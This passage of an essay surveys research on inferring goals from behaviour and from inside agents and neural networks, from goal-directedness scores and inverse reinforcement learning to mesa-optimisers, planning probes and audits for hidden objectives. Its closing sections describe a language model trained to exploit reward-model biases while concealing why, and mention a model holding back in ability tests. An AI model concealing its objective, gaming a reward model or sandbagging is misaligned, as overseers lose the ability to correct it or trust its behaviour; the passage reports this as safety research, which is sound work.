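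2. For every average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the behaviour that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Take whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the mouse actually does, and compare it with a prediction that all moves are equally likely.

A prediction's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's moves, so

goal-directedness = average of [ln P(move | best prediction from the goal) − ln(1 / number of possible moves)]

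If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%. Its score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Giving each move a probability of 50% scores ln ½, or −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves. In base-2 logarithms, these goal-directedness values are 0.28 bits and 1 bit.

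The second step means that an incompetent mouse can still have a goal. It also makes the score independent of the scale of the utilities. Dependence on scale was a problem for attempts to measure optimisation with utilities instead of ranks. If we multiply every utility by ten, the list of behaviours in step two stays the same. The mouse also can't score above zero for anything it doesn't influence, such as the phase of the moon. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

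Any such measure has to deal with utility functions invented to fit the behaviour after the fact. A mouse that always behaves the same way in the same situation perfectly optimises the utility function "do exactly what this mouse does". MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing in advance which variables the utility may depend on, and leaving out the mouse's own moves. If utility can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, and not on the route it takes, there are in effect three possible utility functions: the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers not getting it, or doesn't care.

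This works less well with more detailed variables, as one of their experiments shows. A simulated agent crosses a grid towards a goal while a wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. The researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for the real goal fell, because more kinds of behaviour now succeeded and success was weaker evidence of trying. But when a program searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour best fitted a utility function that rewarded only those squares, which was narrower than the one the researchers had given it.

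Leaving out a variable can also mislead. If the mouse cares about warmth and we measure only cheese, it will seem to have hardly any goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of how much evidence a particular set of variables provides for a goal. They say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goals.

They also prove that if the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through where it and the cheese end up, the mouse scores at least as high for some utility function over those positions as for any over its hunger. We can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting for distant effects. But we can't tell from a high score for reaching the cheese whether the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake or only as a means to something else.

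Recordings of past behaviour aren't enough to calculate the score, because it also depends on what other behaviour would have achieved in the same surroundings. The score can also change when the surroundings do, as they did for people's taste for sugar.

### Many goals for the same behaviour

Computer scientists call the task of working out a goal from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a *reward function*, which gives a number for each action in each situation, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. In the inverse problem, we see the behaviour and look for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. A mouse that runs straight to the cheese might be maximising a reward for eating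 it, or a reward for each step closer. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because all behaviour is then equally good.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change what the mouse prefers. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that experiments can remove most of the rest. If the cheese has always been next to a heater, we can move the heater and see which one the mouse goes to. In principle, someone who can design any surroundings and observe what the mouse does in each can identify its reward function, apart from the choice of zero and unit, provided the mouse behaves perfectly rationally in all of them.

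Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. Suppose a shepherd's flock has thinner fleeces every year. The shepherd may want thin fleeces and be good at choosing sheep, or want heavy fleeces and consistently choose the wrong ones. More observations of the same kind won't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict every choice the shepherd makes.

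In their notation, R is the reward function and p is a *planner*, anything that turns a reward function into behaviour, well or badly. A planner and a reward function fit the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. Even if we know exactly what someone would do in every situation, any reward function can fit, since the planner might produce π whatever the reward is. So whatever a helper does for this person, some reward function that fits all the evidence makes the helper's choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

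The usual remedy when too many hypotheses fit is to prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and consider three absurd explanations:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π anyway.
- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what π says, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
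- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what π says, and always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

Each of these absurd explanations takes only a few extra instructions once we have a program for π. Any correct explanation also contains a program for π, because running its planner on its reward produces π. The absurd explanations are therefore never much longer than the true one. Nor is the true explanation with both parts reversed, so that the person wants the opposite of what they really want and does everything they can to avoid getting it. We can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites, because a program that looks for the lowest number needs no more code than one that looks for the highest.

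Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other kinds of simplicity. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the absurd explanations, because they can run about as fast as the policy π. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would still allow combinations that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also make a stronger claim, that any reasonable account of a human being is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and anyone writing a reasonable account has to take a side. This claim is less convincing, because human behaviour is complicated too, and a long account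 of someone's wants and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it. They offer the claim only as a conjecture, and they don't need it to show that simplicity can't distinguish goals from their opposites.

All these explanations predict the same behaviour, so the ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants predictions. But it means Dennett's test can justify treating something as an agent without settling what it wants.

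### Assumptions that would help

Armstrong and Mindermann think the solution is to make *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. We can't learn these just by observing behaviour. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

A common assumption is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. MacDermott and colleagues' score relies on a similar model, in which behaviour is as random as possible for a given level of success. On this assumption, the shepherd with the thinning flock probably wants thin fleeces. The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. Someone who resolves every January to exercise and gives up every February would seem to want to give up. Researchers can add specific weaknesses, such as impatience, to the model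 and estimate them along with the goals, but they then have to decide what counts as a weakness.

Another idea is to treat apparent mistakes as behaviour that would have been rational in our ancestors' environment. Armstrong and Mindermann mention this idea but object that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution. The objection is serious, since people use contraception to avoid reproducing.

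Another possible way to identify someone's goal is to look at how they reach a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only a pair of tens would beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. In this hand, the two goals are exact opposites. If we could see whether she worked out the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, we would know which goal she had, provided we could tell which part of her thinking was about the cards and which was about Bob.

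### Ability and effort

A system may do badly at a task because it lacks ability or because it lacks effort. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues distinguish between these causes. They first test each of a model's relevant abilities on its own and calculate how well it could do on a larger task if it used them fully. They then compare this with how well it actually does. Someone who can measure and add, but guesses the height of a stack of blocks, is able but not trying very hard. However, a model that held back in the ability tests would later look as if it were doing its best.

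In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to find its way through small mazes one step at a time. The model could see the whole maze, so the researchers could check each step against the best possible route. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers reflected or rotated a maze, or swapped the start and the goal. We would expect this if the model was pursuing the goal and not just following a habit such as going right.

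They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong steps were towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes, the model took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of those runs, compared with 76% when there was no key. With about a hundred runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

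The model's behaviour doesn't settle whether it wanted the key. Arghal and colleagues treat the key as a distraction, which puts the fault in the planner. One could equally say that the model has a slight liking for keys, which puts the fault in the reward. The model may also have falsely believed that the key would be useful, because the instructions explained what keys and doors were. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here even though the experimenters controlled every square of the maze.

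False beliefs make animals' goals harder to infer too. A beetle that tries to mate with a beer bottle may be attracted to bottles, or may mistake the bottle for a female. According to Arghal and colleagues, Alexis Bellot and others proved in 2025 that differences between an agent's internal picture of the world and the world itself strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues therefore also looked inside the model for signs of what it believed and planned.

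### Does the goal depend on the observer?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with problem cases for MacDermott and colleagues' score. If there is no cheese in the mouse's grid, no behaviour is better than any other for getting cheese, so searching for it scores the same as wandering about. Behaviour also makes no difference for a stone that craves cheese but can't move, or for a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes.

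In each case, the score is zero for all behaviour. This is a problem if zero means there is no goal, but not if it means there is no evidence of one. A mouse searching an empty grid may well want cheese, and we could test this by adding some. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such technical problems are fairly easy to fix, perhaps by taking ability into account as Everitt and colleagues do.

They consider it harder to say exactly what the goal is. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would cream cheese do? Does it want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later? However precisely we describe the goal, someone can add a detail and ask whether that was part of it.

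Experiments can answer many of these questions one at a time. For example, we can offer the mouse cream cheese, or feed it first and see whether it still runs. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes another kind of test, based on how goals combine. Suppose a rat sometimes wants the big yellow cheese and a small blue one, and at other times wants the big yellow cheese and a small pink one. If we combine the two goals, the rat should plan one efficient route to all three cheeses, whereas combining the two behaviours it has already learned would generally produce a different route. The route it takes in the new situation is therefore evidence of whether it has goals with parts, or only habits that we describe as goals.

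No series of experiments will rule out every possible extra detail of a goal, but some of the remaining questions may have no answer. If a mouse has never come across buffalo cheese, there may be no fact about whether its goal includes that cheese. The goal would then be vague, but that doesn't mean it depends on who is observing the mouse.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the usual models contain only one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it to mislead the other, and each has to work out what the other thinks it is thinking. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. This limits what we can measure in practice, but it doesn't show that the mice lack definite goals. Rajcic and Søgaard say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it's absent.

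Their main argument is that if we take the intentional stance, attributing goals because they help us predict behaviour, several attributions may be equally good, and we measure only how well a system fits the model we brought to it. They see some use in the measures but want researchers to state the assumptions behind them. They would also prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with many agents.

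*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a measure makes the interpretation explicit by specifying the candidate goals. It accepts that a high score shows only that the behaviour fits *some* goal well, not that this particular goal is the agent's own. That is a considerable concession, but everyone who does the calculation correctly with the same candidate goals, variables and surroundings still gets the same number. Bits of optimisation are likewise relative to a baseline and an ordering, and that doesn't make them a matter of opinion.

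In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) regard having several valid interpretations as a strength. They ask whether a system behaves as an ideal agent would if it had a certain goal and certain beliefs about its surroundings. Every system passes this test for some goal, because any behaviour is optimal if success doesn't depend on what the system does. A stricter test requires a goal and beliefs for which the behaviour is the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that all systems without randomness, including a clockwork toy, pass this test too.

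In their framework, we can't work out a system's beliefs first and its goal afterwards. They suppose that the agent wants to succeed at least once and may not know whether it already has. A castaway who throws messages in bottles into the sea can't tell whether anyone has found one, but throwing another is useful only if nobody has. So the castaway should act as if every bottle so far had failed. The beliefs an observer attributes to the castaway from this behaviour will already reflect the goal.

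*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) replaces the test of prediction with one of consistency. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything relevant.) A system passes if its internal state changes the way a rational agent would revise its beliefs, and if it then acts on those beliefs in pursuit of its goal. This test is stricter than a good fit with behaviour, but applying it requires knowing the system's internal states.

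Dennett didn't think his theory made goals imaginary. In *True Believers* (1981), he imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he telephones an order for shares. But they miss a real pattern if they don't notice that he could have placed the same order with quite different movements, with the same effect on the market. One needs the intentional stance to see this pattern, but the pattern would be there even if nobody took it. This seems the best answer to Rajcic and Søgaard, at least for systems that reach the same result in many different ways. It is less helpful when two goals predict the same pattern, as they do for the shepherd with the thinning flock.

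In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) define goal-directedness as activity that favours the system's own continued viability, a criterion that doesn't refer to prediction. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells all tend to stay in certain states or return to them. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that if this were enough for agency, we couldn't distinguish a system's own standards from those an outsider imposes on it. A thermostat's target temperature comes from whoever set the dial, whereas a cell has to keep rebuilding its membranes and enzymes or it ceases to exist. They also propose ways to test for goal-directedness experimentally.

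This would explain what makes a goal the cell's own. It fits less well when pursuing a goal kills the animal. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die, and a honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. One could count the colony's survival instead of the bee's, but then we have to decide which system the goal belongs to, and we can't do that from the bee's behaviour alone.

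## Whether the goal leaves a trace inside the product

If a bee's behaviour doesn't show what its goal is, we can look inside the bee. Alex Altair's *Draft* on detecting optimisation suggests checking whether a system has a criterion encoded in it, along with sensors and a way to act on what they detect. A thermostat passes easily because its target temperature is marked on a dial. A criterion would be harder to find in a bee or in a neural network, which is a long list of numbers (its *weights*) that training has adjusted until the outputs were good. Does selection for good performance force such a system to contain anything readable? Most of the mathematical work on this question is about whether a successful system must contain a model of its surroundings, which is not the same as containing its goal.

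### Must a good regulator be a model?

The best-known claim comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, and hoped to prove something about what any successful brain must do. In their set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome

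H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

as small as possible, which means making the outcome as predictable as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

To see why, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another. It could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing whichever is more common overall, so it wasn't optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them without doing worse, and so follow a fixed rule with one response for each state.

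Conant and Ashby call such a rule a model of the system. A greenhouse controller that turns on the heating on cold days and opens the vents on hot ones is a model of the weather in this sense. So is a device that does nothing in a deep cave, where the temperature stays the same whatever the weather. Conant and Ashby concede that a regulator can be optimal without being a model if it is needlessly complex, for instance if it tosses a coin to choose between two responses with the same effect. Entropy also takes no account of which outcome the regulator produces. By this measure, a greenhouse that is always at exactly 60 degrees, which kills every plant, is as well regulated as one that is always at 20. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) concludes that a definition this permissive provides no evidence that agents need internal models.

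In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth adds that the proof assumes a regulator that sees the exact state of the system. His repair gives the regulator only some data about the state, and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The best response then depends only on how probable each state is in the light of the data. An optimal regulator with no pointless variation therefore behaves as if it first worked out those probabilities and then forgot the data. But it might get the same responses in some other way. (Wentworth wasn't sure whether this held for entropy, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for that case.)

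Wentworth gives a regulator a memory to show that it must really contain a model. Suppose a machine observes 100 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and must later bet on further tosses at odds it has not yet been given. It can discard the order of the tosses, but it needs the number of heads, because for any two different numbers there are odds at which it should bet differently. Storing that number takes fewer than 7 bits, compared with 100 for the full record. The number of heads is an *abstraction*, a summary that keeps what matters for some range of purposes and drops the rest. If every bet were at even odds, and the machine had no prior reason to favour heads or tails, it would need only one bit, recording whether heads were in the majority.

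Wentworth's argument needs four conditions:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions.
2. Information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to store some of it.
3. Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
4. What arrives later can set many different problems, enough that any two different states of belief call for different decisions in at least one of them.

Under these conditions, the memory must contain the probabilities of the system's possible states, in some code, and nothing else. Without the third condition, the machine could keep the full record of the tosses and bet just as well. So good performance forces the abstraction only if the problems are varied and memory is short.

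*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) does not require optimality or simplicity, only that the system, from some starting point, can keep itself and its surroundings within a set of good states indefinitely. An observer can then always interpret the system as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as it senses changes. But the model may be trivial, which is how the paper accounts for the many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. The observer also chooses which states count as good.

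### Models that an outsider can recover

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, get a more substantial model by assuming a more capable agent. Each goal they give the agent is a sequence of instructions, such as "reach the door, then press the button", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*. The agent's world has a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

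Anyone who can give this agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability P that a particular action leads from one particular state to another. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, if an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent at goals with up to 101 steps, an outsider can recover a probability of one half to within 0.1.

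The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a stiff gate opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it. We tell the robot to push it ten times, and to use its first move to choose between two goals, that the gate opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. When r is 2, "more than" is the better choice and succeeds 62% of the time. When r is 3, "at most" is better and succeeds 65% of the time. A perfect robot therefore switches at 3, and we can infer that the gate opens about three times in ten. More pushes give a finer estimate, while a less competent robot may switch too early or too late.

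Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it pursues only goals it can reach with its next action. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. In a simulated world of 20 states and 5 actions, they tested agents that failed completely at some goals, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. The probabilities recovered from these agents were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

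The word "contain" in the title suggests more than the theorem establishes. Richens and colleagues say the theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A gigantic table listing the right move for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions without listing any of the probabilities. Such a table is implausible because it would need so much memory, but a limit on memory is Wentworth's third condition and not part of their theorem.

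Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. Oddly, the agent would have to know the probabilities even if every state looked the same to it, because the goals refer to the real states. After its first choice it can move at random, and it may reach the goal without finding out. Cifuentes notes that an agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world if its goals were about what it could observe.

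The assumption of competence at every goal is also very strong. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that any imperfect agent that acts only on the current state and the goal falls arbitrarily far short of the best possible performance on some sufficiently deep goal. They propose checking an agent's model one transition at a time, but their procedure requires knowing the true probability of each transition. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only good average performance and shows that agents also need belief-like memory. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that must infer the relevant facts about their situation from experience, and so can keep what they know of the world only in memory.

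None of these theorems recovers a goal, because all of them start from one. Wentworth assumes a utility function, Virgo and colleagues let the observer choose the good states, and Richens and colleagues give the agent its goals. Richens and colleagues present their method as the counterpart to planning, which derives behaviour from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from behaviour and a model. Their method derives a model from behaviour and goals. Someone who comes across an unfamiliar machine has only its behaviour, so both the goal and the model are unknown.

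### The same abstraction for different goals

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) suggests that the abstractions inside a system will often fail even to narrow down what the system is for. He proposes that most details of any part of the world make no difference further away, that a small summary captures those that do, and that a wide variety of minds will learn much the same summaries. For example, a cook needs to know the temperature of an oven but not the exact motions of its air molecules, and a fire inspector needs the temperature too, for quite different reasons.

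Wentworth and David Lorell proved a version of this in *Natural Latents* (2025). A biased coin illustrates their two conditions. The tosses are independent of one another once we know the bias, and either half of a long series is enough to estimate the bias quite accurately. Suppose another observer explains the tosses with different variables but makes the same predictions. If both conditions hold at least approximately, we can work out the bias approximately from that observer's variables. The proof assumes that the two observers make the same predictions, but it doesn't depend on what either wants to do with them.

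Finding a count of heads inside the betting machine doesn't show whether it was built to win money or to lose as much as possible. Both goals require exactly the same count, so the discovery is equally likely under either. We learn more from the information the machine discards. If it keeps only the number of heads, it was not built to answer questions about the order of the tosses, and if it keeps only whether heads were in the majority, it is poorly suited to betting at varied odds. So narrow abstractions reveal more about a purpose than natural ones, which are useful for almost anything.

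Visual systems with different goals can contain similar parts, so an edge detector does not show what the system around it is for. Many cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to rebuild small patches of natural photographs from as few components as possible, and the components it learned also looked like edges. Networks trained to name the objects in photographs usually have edge detectors in their first layer too.

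Edge detectors are still good evidence that something optimised the system, since random weights hardly ever produce a full set of them. But not every useful summary is evidence of optimisation. The level of a lake in autumn summarises how much rain fell over the summer, though not when it fell, and no process selected the lake to do this.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether networks converge on the same abstractions. They listed an item's nearest neighbours in each of two networks and counted how many were on both lists. Vision networks trained in different ways agreed more if they performed better. Better language models also agreed more with vision networks, even though the language models had learned from text and the vision networks mainly from pictures. Huh and colleagues suggest that the more tasks a representation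 has to serve, the fewer representations are suitable. But the agreement between language and vision reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they leave open whether that is a lot.

That study needed a better baseline, which Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić supplied in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They shuffled the items so that any remaining similarity between two networks was accidental, and found that chance alone can give larger networks higher scores. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the networks' overall structure disappeared, but the networks still matched in which items they placed close together. Convergence is also weaker between individual units. Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) that only 1% to 5% of the units in a language model had a close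 counterpart in copies trained from different random starting points.

Networks that produce the same output can differ greatly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that draw the same picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Others were trained in the standard way to copy the finished picture. In the bred network for a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth, while similar changes to the trained network mostly distorted the picture in meaningless ways. In these few small examples, the inside of the network reflects how it was made but not a goal, because the visitors who bred the skull hadn't set out to make one.

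### Networks that learn to optimise

Training can also produce a system that does some optimising of its own. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. By this definition, a bottle cap isn't an optimiser, and neither is a network that has merely memorised good moves. They call an optimiser that arises through training a *mesa-optimiser*.

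A mesa-optimiser, a trained system that is itself an optimiser, may have an objective that differs from the criterion used to train it, because training rewards only its behaviour. If two objectives lead to the same behaviour during training, the rewards don't favour the intended one. Similarly, natural selection favoured reproductive success but produced people who want other things.

Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour mesa-optimisers when tasks are varied and the network has limited room, since a short search procedure can replace a long list of answers. Wentworth notes that his argument about memory is closely related. But a network may also do well with a collection of habits and no objective of its own. The LessWrong post *Optimisation* warns against confusing behaviour guided by predictions with behaviour selected for its results. One commenter doubts that this applies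 to networks, because standard training adjusts a single network in small steps instead of selecting from a population of variants. The warning seems to apply anyway, since those adjustments also depend only on results.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a network on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to get a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the network usually ignored it and ran to the end. So it hadn't learned to pursue the coin wherever it was. Its goal may have been to reach the end of the level, or it may just have had a habit of running right and jumping over things.

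### Looking for a goal inside

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a network would settle such questions. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained another program to identify each network's task from its raw weights, but it did no better than guessing. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, because networks can pursue the same goal in too many ways.

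The experiment doesn't show that much. The networks were linear, so multiplying the layers together gives a single rule, which would usually reveal the task. The weights contained the information, but in a form this particular program couldn't read.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue more convincingly that a goal can lie partly outside the system. A mouse may look for something yellow without representing cheese, and this is a search for cheese because the yellow things around it are cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found cells in mouse brains that track how far the animal has got through a task. A mouse could use these cells to reach its goal without representing the goal itself.

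Some networks seem to represent what they are heading for. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so it appeared to have more than one goal. They found eleven groups of units that tracked the cheese's position, and they could often draw the mouse to a different square by changing these units' activity.

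The intervention matters more than the discovery of a cheese detector, because a mouse that avoided cheese would also need to know where the cheese was. The detector alone is therefore just another abstraction. But this mouse tends to move *towards* the place where the researchers make the detector respond, which distinguishes its goal from the opposite one. The intervention also demonstrates retargetability, which Flint used to distinguish the robot from the valley.

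A plan is another thing one might find. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network on it without building in any planning procedure, and found that it solved more puzzles if they gave it extra time to compute before moving. Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside a network of this type in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their method had three parts:

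1. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from the network's internal activity which way it would later push a box off each square. These did much better than probes that saw only the board.
2. They made the network wait for five moves at the start, and found that the plan the probes read became more accurate during the wait.
3. They altered the activity to represent a different route, and the network often followed it.

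The third test rules out the possibility that the probes had merely found something correlated with the plan. In related work, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) examined a network with 1.29 million weights and noticed that it sometimes walked in circles before a difficult puzzle. The circling gives the network more time to compute, though it looks pointless from outside. In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues partly worked out how the network plans. It extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and abandons paths that run into obstacles. Some of its weights encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game.

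This is good evidence that training can produce a planner that nobody designed. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the marked squares are visible on the board and a spectator could easily guess the network's goal from them. A plan also shows where the boxes will go, but not whether the network would have the same goal in a different game.

### An audit for a hidden objective

A harder test is to hide the objective and see whether anyone can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Training a language model typically involves a *reward model*, another program that scores its answers. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to avoid admitting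 why. It also exploited the remaining biases, which it had only read about. This suggests that it had a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find it. Some of the successful teams used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activity into many features, some of which people can recognise. These teams found features that responded to text about biased reward models.

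Access to the training documents probably helped a great deal, and those documents are a record of how the product was made rather than part of the product itself. With only four teams, we can't tell how much the weights contributed by themselves. The teams also knew that there was something to find, so the exercise didn't measure how often auditors would report an objective in a model without one.

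Later researchers have used AI agents to do the searching. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a team at Anthropic reported that a single agent identified the same hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and that pooling findings from many attempts raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The investigating agent did best with tools that only questioned the models, although tools for examining their internals sometimes helped. Hidden behaviours were easier to find in models trained on invented documents than in models trained on examples of the behaviour, so what auditors can find depends partly on the training method.

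In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder and colleagues give a possible reason. They compared models' internal activity before and after extra training on a narrow subject, as the models read the first few words of unrelated text. The activity had shifted, and when they amplified the shift, the model wrote text that resembled the training material. Such a trace shows what the training was about, though not whether the model wants anything, and finding it requires a copy of the model from before that training. It may also be a sign of overly narrow training, because mixing ordinary text into the training material largely removed it.
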